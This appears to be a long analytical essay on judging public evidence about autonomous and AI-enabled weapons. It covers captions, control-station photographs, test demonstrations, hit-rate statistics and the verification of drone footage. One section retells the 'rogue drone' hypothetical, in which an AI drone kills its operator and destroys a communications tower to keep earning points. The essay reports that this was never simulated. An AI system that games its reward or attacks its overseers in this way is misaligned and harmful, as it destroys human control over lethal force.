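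The archive also changes after publication. In a February 2025 memo, the Department of Defense (2025) ordered the removal of material on diversity, equity and inclusion, including a systematic removal from DVIDS. The Army is also closing the web pages of many smaller units and plans to move their imagery to higher-level accounts and DVIDS, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army optimizes digital footprint to enhance communication*. Neither measure is about weapons, but a researcher who finds no picture of a system today can't conclude that no unit ever posted one. It is safer to save a picture with its caption and record number as soon as it turns up.

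For weapons, the 2011 instruction's exclusions matter more than its rules on editing. It generally does not apply to imagery from weapons and uncrewed vehicles, to the command-and-control imagery that weapons produce as they operate, or to visual data from acquisition tests that reflect a weapon's capabilities and limits. It does apply if the imagery documents combat operations or the first launch of a major system, unless the military holds it solely for intelligence purposes. Staff must number, caption and keep the imagery that the instruction covers, but this does not make it public. Recordings of the operator's own screen are therefore probably among the least likely to reach DVIDS by the normal route.

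### Reading a control station from a still

In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) describes an interface as the hardware and software through which an operator watches a system, changes its settings and overrides it. Information passes in both directions. For example, an operator might enter a target's coordinates, and the system might return its own coordinates and an estimate of collateral damage.

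An analyst can use a sharp photograph to count the people at a control station and see whether they use a joystick, a keyboard or a touchscreen. The screen may show a map beside live video, and buttons for approving or aborting an attack. One person watching eight video windows can give each less attention than a person watching one, regardless of the manufacturer's claims about supervision.

A single photograph can show that an operator's station has a video pane, but it can hardly ever show that the station lacks one, because the video may be on a second screen just outside the picture. The officer who approves strikes may also be out of view, talking to the operator through a headset from another building. To show that something is missing, an analyst needs pictures from several angles and dates, or a manual.

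Input devices are also easy to misread. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones in which the operators wanted to "fly the camera", meaning that they cared about pointing it at the right place rather than steering the aircraft. The designers concentrated on interfaces that removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw. A station without a control stick is therefore good evidence that software flies the aircraft, but it does not show who chooses the targets.

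According to Puscas, operators must be able to monitor an autonomous system's status (observability), understand how it will behave (predictability) and influence what it does (directability). A photograph is most useful for assessing observability, because it can show status panels and video windows. It cannot show the operator's training or how the system behaves over many missions, which predictability depends on. A visible abort button is some evidence of directability, but the picture cannot show whether the command would reach the weapon in time, or at all if the enemy were jamming the link.

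Puscas reports recommendations that an interface should indicate which mode the automation is in and when it is near the limits of what it can handle. In most photographs, these indications would be too small to read or inside a menu. Even a legible mode label would show only the mode in use when the photograph was taken, quite possibly during practice.

The software may never display confidence values to the operator, and if a publicity picture shows a truck with "97%" beside it, the figure could come from a live sensor, an old recording or a designer's mock-up. A still photograph also doesn't show whether the operator had four seconds or four minutes to object, or what the rules of engagement were.

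A tidy display does not necessarily make a system easy to understand. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Puscas warns that people may read this as a call for simple displays. Many specialists in cognitive engineering think a simple display merely hides a complicated system from its user.

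Photographs are weakest as evidence of what the operator understands. Researchers divide a person's awareness of a situation into perceiving what is there, grasping what it means and predicting what will happen next. A photograph shows at most what the operator could have perceived. Puscas recounts that before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a badly designed display gave the controllers the impression that the aircraft was descending towards them. A photograph of that control room would have shown trained people watching working screens, but not their mistaken impression of the aircraft's path.

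Photographs can also make operators look more attentive than they usually are. Puscas considers it unreasonable to expect people in a supervising role to stay alert constantly, and the more reliable the automation, the less ready they are to take over when it fails. A photographer who visits for an hour, or asks the crew to look at the screen, will get pictures of alert operators even if their attention often lapses at other times.

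### One training photograph and its two captions

The department's style guide prints two captions for the same photograph, one incorrect and one correct. The photograph shows a guard with a radio rather than a weapon operator, but photographers follow the same rules when they caption pictures of operators.

In the rejected caption, Staff Sergeant James Foster (right), of the Air Force's 736th Security Forces Squadron, is using "radio communications" to check the status of an entry control point. He is at Williamson Airfield in the Shoalwater Bay Training Area in Queensland, Australia, on 22 July 2013. The model caption leaves out the radio and the airfield.

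Without a caption, a viewer would see an airman and a radio. The word "right" suggests that someone else is also in the frame. Neither caption names this person, and the guide lets photographers leave people in the background unidentified.

The photographer's caption gives Foster's name and squadron and says he is checking the status of a checkpoint. The picture doesn't confirm what he is doing, since he could also be reporting a problem, asking for permission or testing the radio. The caption is still decent evidence as a witness's statement, because the photographer was there and could ask him.

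The date and place identify the occasion, but the word "training" appears only in the name of the area, and neither caption specifies the exercise or Foster's part in it. The guide elsewhere calls for a sentence on why a scene matters, so the complete record may have included one. If a website shortened the caption to "a US airman checks an entry control point", its readers would lose the only sign that this was practice.

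The guide cuts the radio from the caption because anyone can see it in the photograph. This makes sense for a picture editor but makes research harder. A search of captions for "radio" would miss the photograph unless someone had added the word as a keyword, and the guide allows no more than six keywords. A photographer following the same advice might cut "using a tablet" from a caption about a drone operator. Viewers could see the tablet, but probably not which program was running on it or what its buttons did.

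Two more of the guide's rules limit the information in captions. Photographers may not quote people in captions, so the operator's own explanation has to appear elsewhere. They must also describe the moment of the picture, "not what came before or after", which excludes who found the target and what would have happened if the operator had done nothing.

Suppose Foster had been watching a drone's video on a tablet. An air force would be equally happy to publish that picture whether the drone needed his approval for each strike or would attack unless he stopped it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the photograph should hardly change anyone's opinion about how the drone was controlled.

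### Observing what people do on video

Video shows some of what happens before and after the moment captured in a photograph, and often includes sound. Austin and Bramsen (2023), in *Visual (data) observation in International Relations*, argue that scholars of world politics make too little use of this. These scholars usually interpret what an image means politically and how it affects audiences. For instance, they have studied how photographs of torture at Abu Ghraib prison became famous, but have rarely used such photographs to learn how torture is done. Austin and Bramsen want scholars to observe what images show as well as interpret them.

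Researchers have described three ways of observing people on video. Behaviouralist researchers treat video as a record of natural behaviour. They break it into steps, code the steps and look for general rules, often across many recordings. Performative researchers want to know what an action means to the people involved, and they usually combine video with other methods. One of them, Spinney, showed cyclists footage of their own rides, freezing it and slowing it down while he interviewed them. Ecological researchers study how people accomplish something together, moment by moment, with the tools and surroundings they have, and whether the same methods recur in other situations.

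A behaviouralist might time 200 approvals by weapon operators. A researcher using the performative approach might replay a recording to an operator and ask why they paused at a certain point. An ecological study might follow how an operator and a commander use a screen to reach a decision together.

Austin and Bramsen present the behaviouralist approach mainly as an example of what they want to avoid, because its users tend to assume that recordings are objective and that emotions look the same everywhere. That is a fair criticism of reading emotions from faces, but less so of measuring time. The interval between an alert and the operator's approval would be one of the most useful figures to have if it came from a representative set of recordings, but outsiders have no such set.

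Bramsen's work on the Northern Ireland Assembly shows why recordings are useful even when a written record exists. She counted seven times that members laughed in the video of a single session, while laughter appears only six times in the official transcripts of 188 meetings between 1998 and 2002. A clerk who leaves out laughter will probably leave out hesitation too, which could be important in a record of a strike.

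### The dispute over the Baghdad helicopter video

Austin and Bramsen's main example is a recording from the gun camera of an American helicopter. On 12 July 2007 its crew fired on people in Baghdad, killing two Reuters employees and, according to WikiLeaks, more than a dozen others. Chelsea Manning leaked the recording, and WikiLeaks published it on 5 April 2010 under the title "Collateral Murder". It released a version of about 40 minutes with only subtitles added, and an 18-minute edit with an introduction and explanatory labels. Saugmann (2019) reports in *Military techno-vision* that the edit had more than 16 million online views and the long version had 2.8 million.

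Saugmann asks why such a vivid recording settled so little. US officials accepted that it was genuine but denied that viewers could judge the attack from it. They compared watching it to looking at the war "through a soda straw". Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, complained that the video didn't show what happened before or after, and said the crew had been acting in "split-second situations" in the fog of war.

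Saugmann points out that this defence implies American forces do not see their targets very well. The crew told army investigators that visibility had been good until their own fire raised dust. The soda-straw argument is also weaker than Gates needed, because a narrow view is a serious handicap in establishing what the people on the ground were doing, but less of a handicap in establishing what the crew could see through the gunsight, although they also had their briefing, their radio and a view out of the cockpit.

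Saugmann is nearly as critical of WikiLeaks. Its cuts and labels lead viewers to one interpretation, and he compares them with videos in which the Israeli military labels a building as a rocket factory seconds before a missile destroys it. In both cases, text gives a definite identity to people and buildings that viewers could not otherwise tell apart. Audiences used to such editing have little practice interpreting ambiguous footage, so officials can easily claim that only professionals know how to read it.

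The sociologists Elsey, Mair and Kolanoski, whose study Austin and Bramsen summarise, asked instead what went into the crew's assessment of the situation before they fired. They gathered background on the incident, then transcribed the recording in minute detail, combining what they could see with what they called their "best hearings" of the radio talk.

They concluded that the attacks in the video belong to one continuous episode and can't be understood separately, because the crew interpreted each new event in the light of earlier ones. They also concluded that what the crew saw made sense to them given their mission and the wider counterinsurgency campaign in Iraq at the time. Austin and Bramsen add that this does not excuse the shooting. If the campaign predisposed crews to see armed enemies, critics can ask who designed it that way.

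Austin and Bramsen describe Saugmann's study as being about the video and the other study as being about the event, and say they need both kinds. The two studies also complement each other on the disputed question of the fog of war. A crew with good visibility can see that a man is carrying something long but still not know what it is, and this crew mistook a camera for a grenade launcher. A transcript can show how such a mistake carries over from one moment to the next, and Saugmann explains why even an excellent transcript will not end an argument about blame.

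The transcript method has its own weaknesses. Anyone who studies the video today knows how it ended and may have read WikiLeaks' subtitles before listening to the voices, which could affect what they hear. Crews know that others are listening, and they make many judgements without saying anything. This is also one incident, made public by a leak, so it cannot show how American helicopter crews usually decided whether to fire.

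### When software makes part of the assessment

Elsey, Mair and Kolanoski could reconstruct the crew's reasoning because several people had to talk to one another. Target-recognition software identifies targets without any such conversation. If a program drew a box around a man and labelled him "armed", and the operator silently pressed "approve" four seconds later, a recording of the screen would not show why the operator agreed.

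A researcher can still transcribe the recording by noting when the box appears and when the operator presses the button. From those times, the researcher could tell that the operator had at most four seconds to consider the label, but not whether the operator examined the man in those seconds, had already been watching him for ten minutes, or simply trusted the box.

A recording shows even less about the program's part in the decision. Crew members often voice their doubts, for example by asking a colleague to look again, but the program draws the same box whether its confidence is barely above the threshold or near the maximum, unless the designers chose to display the difference. The recording also omits people the program scanned but did not mark, so a researcher cannot tell how selective the program was.

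Part of the assessment took place long before the mission, when people labelled the images from which the software learned. Saugmann writes that when even experts disagreed about an object, the builders of one civilian image database took a majority vote and recorded the result as the "ground truth". For the first training sets of Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, people individually labelled more than 150,000 images. Saugmann does not report how they resolved disagreements. But if they also used majority votes, and three out of five labellers called an object a weapon, the software would have learned "weapon" and an operator would not see that two labellers had disagreed.

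The finding that the Baghdad crew built each judgement on earlier ones suggests a further problem. A program can keep a label attached to a vehicle for as long as it tracks it, so an operator who comes on shift an hour later may take over the first classification without anyone having repeated or questioned it. A researcher could at least search a crew's conversation for the moment when a guess became an accepted fact.

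To study such a decision as closely as the Baghdad shooting, researchers would need the software's log, synchronised with the screen recording and the sound. The log would need to include the software version, the confidence values, the threshold and any settings the operator had changed. Some designers want to show operators more of this information, in dashboards that reveal part of how the AI reached its result. Puscas considers these efforts important but warns that they make the operator's task more complex and can weaken human control. A recording of such a dashboard would show which explanation the operator received, but not whether they understood it.

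### Stock and promotional pictures of military AI

Many pictures that accompany articles about military AI are not evidence of how any system operates. *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (Nadibaidze, 2024) describes the common types: metallic humanoids with guns and red eyes, often with a reference to the Terminator films, and soldiers in virtual-reality headsets against a blue background of running code. Other publishers use photographs of real drones and ground robots, frequently from the US military's free collection. The MQ-9 Reaper is a popular choice, although Nadibaidze notes that it is not an autonomous weapon.

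Serious institutions use such pictures too. Diplomats arriving at a conference on regulating autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024 saw a cut-out of a metallic robot. The Dutch government promoted its 2023 summit on responsible military AI with a headset picture from a US Navy research centre.

Nadibaidze objects that these images misrepresent the subject. Science fiction imagery makes military AI seem like a thing of the future, though armed forces already use it. Pictures of humanoids suggest that conscious machines will replace soldiers, when most military plans involve people working with software. Pictures of robots turning on their makers make the outcome look inevitable and hide the people who decided to build and buy the systems. The emphasis on guns also draws attention away from data analysis and decision-support software.

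She supports this with examples but does not count pictures or test what viewers take from them, so the effect on public opinion is a reasonable guess. She also acknowledges that campaigners use popular culture to attract attention, and some editors add a caption saying that killer robots do not look like this. The objection to misused photographs of real equipment is stronger because it doesn't depend on how viewers react. An article on autonomous weapons that carries a photograph of a Reaper gives a false example.

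Nadibaidze prefers pictures of military personnel looking at data on screens, and would like to see more pictures of the people behind the systems and the people the systems might harm, including civilians. She concedes that pictures of personnel at screens mostly come from the same free collections and tend to show training or experiments rather than war.

Scholars also use such photographs. Hepworth and colleagues open their paper on military human-robot interaction with two US Department of Defense photographs, which they present as "contemporary command and control interfaces". They credit the photographers, a lance corporal and a sergeant, but give no date, place, unit or type of equipment. Readers who want to know whether the screens were being used in an operation or an exercise would have to find the original captions.

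## Public demonstrations and announced tests

Armed forces and companies also demonstrate weapons to invited audiences, or announce after a test that a weapon worked. A demonstration can reveal more than a brochure or photograph because the weapon has to find and hit a target while people watch. But the organisers choose most of the conditions and usually control what the public sees of the result. In December 2026, for example, the Finnish company Patria demonstrated SWARMR, an AI-enabled drone system, at a closed event on a Finnish training area, according to *Patria demonstrates AI-enabled SWARMR drone system in Finland* (Singsit, 2026). The public learns about closed events mainly from the host and its guests.

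### What the organisers fix in advance

The organisers of a demonstration choose its targets. A lone armoured vehicle on snow is easy for a camera to find, and a test without tractors or ambulances cannot show whether the software would confuse them with military vehicles. BAE Systems announced that a guided rocket launched from a drone had destroyed air and ground targets in American trials. EX2's *BAE Systems demonstrates UAS-launched munitions* points out that the company did not disclose the targets' range or speed. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how difficult the shots were.

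Organisers of public demonstrations pick the terrain, can wait for clear weather, and decide whether anyone will jam the radio link. On its product page *HX-2*, the German company Helsing advertises that its strike drone can search for and engage targets "even without a signal", and promises that a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. Both can be true if a person picks the target before jamming cuts the link, but nobody can call the drone back after that. A test without jamming therefore leaves out the situation in which the operator has least control.

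Rehearsal also changes the operator's task. If the organisers parked every vehicle on the range as a target, an operator who approves a strike has no real decision to make. The footage may show that the approval button works, but not how the same person would judge a truck that might belong to a farmer. A similar problem arises when a company demonstrates targeting software on data it has prepared.

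Most live tests have safety staff ready to take over or stop the flight, a role that may not exist in combat. If the safety pilot never intervenes, viewers may conclude that the machine needed no supervision, even though someone was supervising it throughout.

Finally, someone edits the recording. A cut between launch and impact can remove a failed approach, a long wait or an operator's correction.

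Most of the staging in public demonstrations and announced tests is ordinary test control. Engineers hold conditions steady to learn what caused a result, and safety rules require cleared ranges. Selective presentation is a problem because the announcement leaves out conditions or failures that would change how people understand the result, though every picture in it may be genuine. Deception goes further and leads the audience to believe something false, for instance by presenting a remotely piloted drone as one that steers itself.

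### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The Homing Overlay Experiment, an American missile defence programme of the 1980s, involved both deception and ordinary test control. The Army tried to destroy a dummy warhead in space by steering an interceptor into it with an infrared sensor. The first three attempts missed. The fourth succeeded in June 1984, and officials presented it as proof that the approach could work.

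In 1993 the New York Times quoted four former Reagan administration officials who said the Pentagon had rigged the 1984 test. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* repeated their claim that the deception had misled Congress as well as the Soviet Union. Members of Congress asked their audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate.

The auditors found that the Army had planned to deceive the Soviet Union. It had put explosives on the target, to be set off if the interceptor passed close by without hitting it, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. According to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), the plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their outcomes. GAO found no evidence that the Pentagon had deceived Congress about the fourth. The former officials were right that a secret deception programme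 existed but, on the auditors' evidence, wrong about the fourth test.

GAO also examined whether the interceptor had a hidden guidance system and whether the target's infrared emissions were appropriate. The Army had made the fourth target easier to detect by warming it before launch and flying it side-on. An easy target is reasonable in an early test because engineers first need to know whether a collision is possible. But a hit on a warmed target is weaker evidence that the interceptor could find an enemy's warhead, and an announcement that omitted the warming would make the success look more impressive than it was.

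Film could not have settled the dispute, because a collision and a well-timed explosion would both appear as a flash. The auditors needed the programme's records, and they published their findings ten years after the test.

### What a few successes can prove

Even a completely honest demonstration usually consists of very few attempts. Suppose a weapon hits its target with the same probability *p* every time, and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* hits in *n* attempts is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

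chance of *n* hits in *n* attempts = *pⁿ*

If a weapon hits its target on every attempt, an analyst can rule out, at 95% confidence, any hit rate that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. One hit in one attempt rules out only hit rates below 5%. Ten hits in ten attempts rule out rates below about 74%, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. Ruling out every rate below 95% would take 59 hits in a row.

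Publishing only selected footage weakens the evidence further. If a weapon hits 30% of the time and the company films five attempts, the chance that all five miss is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the company has an 83% chance of filming at least one hit. A weapon that hits 90% of the time would almost certainly produce one too, so a single published hit is only about 1.2 times as likely with the better weapon as with the worse one.

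That likelihood ratio depends on how the company decides what to publish. If it had announced one attempt in advance and promised to show the result, a hit would be three times as likely from the good weapon. If it had announced five attempts and all five had hit, the ratio would be 243. The video of each hit might look the same in all these cases. Combat clips have the same problem when units post their hits and withhold their misses.

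In a demonstration at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 13 January 2026, one operator sent three small armed drones against three targets, and all three hit. The American company Auterion supplied the software. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026), the company argues that the test validated a "1:N" ratio, in which one operator handles many targets.

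Three hits would rule out hit rates below about 37% if they were independent, but the drones ran the same software on the same range in one coordinated attack, so a single fault might have stopped all of them. For such faults, the event was closer to one trial than three. It also tested the ratio only for *N* = 3, and an operator who can examine three targets may not be able to examine thirty.

Defense and Munitions reported that the company's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, nevertheless declared that "the one-pilot, one-drone model is obsolete". More usefully, it also reported that the operator assigned objectives and authorised the use of lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying, collision avoidance and terminal guidance. By that account a person was in the loop, but it would help to know whether the operator approved each strike separately and how long each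 approval took.

Auterion (2025) had announced a larger event for government customers in Munich a month earlier, with eight short-range drones and two fixed-wing aircraft "guided by human operators". Army Recognition's *Auterion's AI swarm drone strike test signals the future battlefield* reports the company's claim that its onboard computer can guide a drone automatically to a target the operator has selected. Despite the talk of swarms, Auterion advertises the software mostly for flying the drones, not for deciding what they attack.

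### The Swedish drone that ranked its targets

InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) summarises an account by the technology site TechRadar of a Swedish test in January 2026. A small BAE Systems drone called ALMA flew over a snowy range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The software came from Scaleout Systems, a company that grew out of Uppsala University. People defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene, and the drone stayed connected throughout.

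Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how this kind of software chooses which vehicle to pursue. A vision model marks and classifies each vehicle in the camera image. The program estimates the vehicle's distance by comparing its apparent size with the approximate real size of its type, and combines repeated sightings to determine its position. It then scores every detected vehicle on criteria that people can configure for the mission and pursues the one with the highest score. If the drone loses sight of that vehicle, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

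The software therefore chose the particular vehicle, while people chose the area and the limits. If those people also set the scoring, they had largely decided in advance which type of vehicle would score highest. Under the Pentagon's definition, the drone was acting as an autonomous weapon because it selected and attacked a target without further intervention. But if the standby pilot could stop the attack, as seems likely, a person was on the loop.

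The headlines emphasised different parts of this arrangement. Amir (2026) adds, in the rest of the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, that it had "relied on a human-drawn map", which is fair because a person had drawn the area on a map. Downing (2026) says in the headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* that the drones "require no human input and zero external comms". The software ran on the drone's own computer, so it may well need no link to pick a target. But people supplied input before the flight, and the test had a continuous connection, so it cannot show how the drone behaves once the connection fails.

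Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) reports that a NATO programme selected Scaleout in 2025. The Swedish defence industry association SOFF identifies the programme as DIANA, the alliance's accelerator for start-ups. DIANA gives companies access to test centres, advice and investors, according to NATO DIANA's *Autonomy & Unmanned Systems*. Being "NATO-backed" in this sense doesn't mean that NATO ran this test or certified the drone.

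BAE Systems Bofors hosted the three-day Winter Demo 2026 in Karlskoga for about 20 start-ups and technology companies, but its press release did not mention the strike, according to InternetUA. The release is evidence that the event took place, but an investigator could not use it to confirm what the drone hit.

Like the September reports, Scaleout's own article from February describes a test in Karlskoga, but with a different drone, the Airolit S1, and with a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as the target types. It may therefore describe another flight. Scaleout reports that the drone located targets to within one or two metres, but gives neither the number of runs nor the hit rate. It also acknowledges that heavy fog "challenged our object detection models", which is more informative than most of the article's praise.

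Other parts are plainly promotional. The article opens with a drone "deep in the Swedish arctic" that has no help from GPS, but Karlskoga is roughly 800 km south of the Arctic Circle, and a later passage lists GPS drift among the sources of error.

The story became even less accurate as other outlets rewrote it. The summary on InternetUA ends with an unrelated item about an American drone, which the US Army designed in under ten minutes, built within 24 hours and flew for 50 minutes longer than the previous record. In *瑞典AI無人機成功自主攻擊 2026年試驗展無人干預*, published on the Taiwanese portal Yam News, 林 (2026) credited the Swedish drone with all three achievements. Both articles probably drew on the same chain of reports, and someone along the way conflated the two aircraft.

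If the September account is accurate, the drone performed the whole sequence, from detection to attack, at least once. This supports the claim that the system has the function, but it provides very little evidence about the hit rate and none about whether any armed force has bought the drone with this software or would allow its crews to use it.

### When users and trial results disagree with the promotion

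Russia's Uran-9 is a remote-controlled ground vehicle with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. Its promoters showed it in videos and offered it for export, and the army displayed it in Moscow's Victory Day parade in May 2018. Officials' statements that Russian forces had tested it in Syria sounded like an endorsement.

In June 2018, Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a defence ministry institute, gave a much less favourable account at a conference in St Petersburg. Operators could control the vehicle from no more than about 300 to 500 metres away, although its makers had advertised a range of several kilometres. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The cannon malfunctioned, the sights performed worse than promised and the vehicle could not fire accurately while moving.

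Anisimov's statement deserves considerable weight because he worked for the ministry buying the vehicle and had little to gain by exaggerating its faults. It also gave details about the operators that a parade could not show. A person formally controlled the Uran-9 at every moment, but could neither steer it nor fire its weapons while the link was down. The makers later said they had corrected the problems, so the account may not describe later versions.

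Western companies have faced similar contradictions. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that the Virtus, an attack drone from the German start-up Stark, had missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. Stark replied that crashes were part of how it tested and improved its drones. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using the American company Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because the drones crashed and failed to hit their targets. Anduril also called failures a normal part of rapid development.

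That reply is reasonable, since a company that never crashed a prototype would probably be testing too gently. But if crashes are routine, footage of a hit is hard to interpret unless the company also publishes the number of attempts.

Small samples also limit what critics can conclude from failed tests. Four misses in four attempts rule out only hit rates above about 53%, at 95% confidence. That result would be surprising for a drone that usually hits its target, but it does not show that the drone never hits. People who leak trial results may also favour a competitor.

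In November 2026, Germany's procurement office said that two one-way attack drone variants, apparently from Stark and its rival Helsing, had passed live-fire trials. Höller (2026) reports in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that this brought the drones a step closer to first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year. A customer's assessment is better evidence than a company's video because the customer bears the consequences if the weapon fails. How much better depends on the number of shots, the pass mark and whether anyone jammed the drones.

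### The "rogue drone" that nobody had tested

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulated drone test that was widely reported but never took place. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying air defence missiles. When its operator refused permission for a strike, which kept it from scoring, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to reach it.

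The society published a summary of the talk, and the story spread worldwide as an account of a real simulation. The Air Force then denied running one. Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, quotes its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, calling the scenario "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run the experiment.

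The Air Force's denial alone would deserve some suspicion, since it had an obvious reason to play the story down. But the original speaker also withdrew the claim, and nobody had produced a date, a program or a log for the supposed simulation. Readers may have believed the story partly because the behaviour is plausible in principle, since software trained to maximise a score can find ways of doing so that its designers did not intend. That plausibility is a reason to test for the behaviour, but it does not show that anyone ran the simulation.

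### Official test reports and their limits

The best check on a demonstration is a report by testers who count every attempt and do not sell the weapon. Congress required the Pentagon to set up an office for this, and it did so in 1984. According to GAO, before a major weapon goes beyond its first small production runs, the office's director must tell Congress whether the testing was adequate and the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director also reports on testing every year.

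An audit can reveal that an announced success rests on selected data. In June 1997 the Pentagon flew a missile defence sensor past a mock warhead and several decoys to test whether software could tell them apart. Boeing had built the sensor and TRW the software. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) reports that the sensor did not cool properly and often detected objects that weren't there. The contractors disclosed these problems in stages. Ten months after the flight, they also disclosed that their claim of success for the software rested on about a third of the signals collected. Excluding data from a faulty sensor can be legitimate, but anyone who knew only of the claimed success could not have known how much the contractors had excluded. Later tests used fewer decoys, so a success in one of them would not have shown that the software could handle the original set.

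Official evaluators often depend on the people they are evaluating. A team of outside scientists reviewed the TRW software for the government and concluded that it was well designed, but they used data that the contractors had already processed. GAO's companion report, *Missile Defense* (2002), found that the review had therefore neither proved nor disproved the contractors' claim. GAO (1984) made similar criticisms of another Pentagon programme, which ran joint tests involving several services. That programme relied on weapons developers and the services for expertise and money, and some of its reports rested on faulty interpretations or lacked proper qualifications.

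Audits of tests can also be disputed. In the *Ghosroy Final Letter* (2005) to Congressman Howard Berman, Subrata Ghoshroy, a GAO analyst who had worked on the 1997 flight test, accused the agency of ignoring evidence in its review that the contractors had misrepresented the results. GAO stood by its findings.

Secrecy limits these reports further. The public version of GAO's 1984 review omits classified information, which for a weapon probably includes the conditions in which it fails. Official testing has also become less extensive, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's test office by about half in May 2025, to 46 people. The legal duty to report before full production applies to major programmes. It may never cover a small drone that an army buys quickly and in modest numbers, even if the maker advertises that it can choose its own targets.

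## Combat footage released by the warring sides

Both sides in the war in Ukraine publish many short videos of drone strikes. Unlike a company's test film, these videos can show a weapon in use against an enemy who is hiding, moving or jamming the weapon's signal, and some show the same picture the operator saw.

Video can also make a weapon famous. The Lancet, a loitering munition made by the Russian company ZALA, entered the war in summer 2022, when few weapons let their operators see the target at the moment of impact. In Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* (2026), a Ukrainian drone analyst argues that American HIMARS rocket launchers were more effective at the time and that Ukraine had far more of them. He thinks the Lancet became famous because people could watch its strikes on video.

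### From the drone's camera to a public channel

A drone that crashes into its target normally destroys any recording on board, so the surviving video is either the drone's transmission, recorded at the control station, or film from a second aircraft. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes a Ukrainian team he served with for six months. The operator wears video goggles to steer a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter. A navigator usually watches the same picture alongside video from reconnaissance drones.

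The Lancet typically works with a reconnaissance drone called the Z-16. According to *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), the Z-16 searches for targets and relays the Lancet's signal. Its operator also watches the strike and orders another if the first fails. One attack can therefore produce two recordings, and only the Z-16's recording can continue after impact.

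The unit then decides which recordings to use. Editors often remove the search for the target, add a logo and music, and blur coordinates that could help the enemy find the crew. Once approved, the clip may appear on the unit's Telegram channel, the manufacturer's website or a defence ministry's account. Other accounts download it, crop it and repost it with new captions. Many platforms also compress the video and strip its metadata, the file's record of when, where and on what device it was made.

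The first cut to the footage is the most harmful for research on human-machine interaction because it removes the minutes in which the crew found the target, discussed it and perhaps asked for permission.

### Checking a clip

An investigator first looks for the earliest copy of the clip, for example by searching the web for matching frames. This copy usually has the best picture and the original caption, and its posting time sets the latest possible date for the attack. The investigator can find the location by matching road junctions, roofs and tree lines against satellite images. Once the location is known, shadows indicate the time of day, and a building that is intact in a dated satellite image but ruined in the clip sets the earliest date for the footage. The shape of the wings or the layout of the screen may identify the weapon, although recovered wreckage is better evidence. The investigator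 then compares the clip with witness accounts, hospital records and any film from another camera.

*Citizen Media Research and Verification*, a guide for human rights researchers, puts collecting and preserving the material before all of these checks. This order makes sense because a channel can delete a post at any time. Investigators commonly save the file with its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

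The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, sets out international standards for such work. It divides an investigation into online inquiries, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. It does not concentrate on particular software, because software changes. Lawyers who want to use a video in court typically have to establish that it is authentic and document its chain of custody, meaning who has held the file and what they did with it. The protocol's cover picture is a deepfake satellite image.

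The protocol also distinguishes between "crime-based" evidence, which concerns what happened, and "linkage" evidence, which connects a suspect to it. Strike clips are usually much better as crime-based evidence, because the operator is off camera and the name of a Telegram channel does not prove which unit flew the drone, let alone who approved the attack.

### The attack on a cyclist in Kherson

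Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) documents an attack for which investigators had both the drone's video and the victim's testimony. On 28 September 2024, Anastasia Pavlenko, aged 23, was cycling to an appointment in Kherson, a Ukrainian city near the front line, when she saw a drone take off from the roof of a house. It followed her for nearly 300 metres and dropped a munition as she approached the Antonivka Bridge. The explosion injured her neck, leg and rib, and she rode on towards an underpass with flat tyres. Human Rights Watch verified two videos from Russian military-affiliated Telegram channels that included this drone's footage.

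An investigator can check such footage against many details in Pavlenko's account: a lone cyclist, the route to the bridge, the long pursuit, and a rider who keeps going after an explosion. An unrelated clip with a false caption would be unlikely to match them all. The bridge is a fixed landmark, so the place is easier to confirm than the date, which depends more on her testimony and any medical records. A survivor who has already seen the video might unconsciously add details from it to her account, but her injuries are evidence independent of the video.

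The case also provides unusually good evidence about what the operator could see. At 15 km/h, an ordinary cycling speed, 300 metres takes 72 seconds, so anyone watching the drone's video had more than a minute to notice that the target was a person on a bicycle. Some commercial quadcopters can automatically keep a camera on a moving person, so the length of the pursuit does not prove that someone steered the drone throughout, but an operator using that function could still have seen her.

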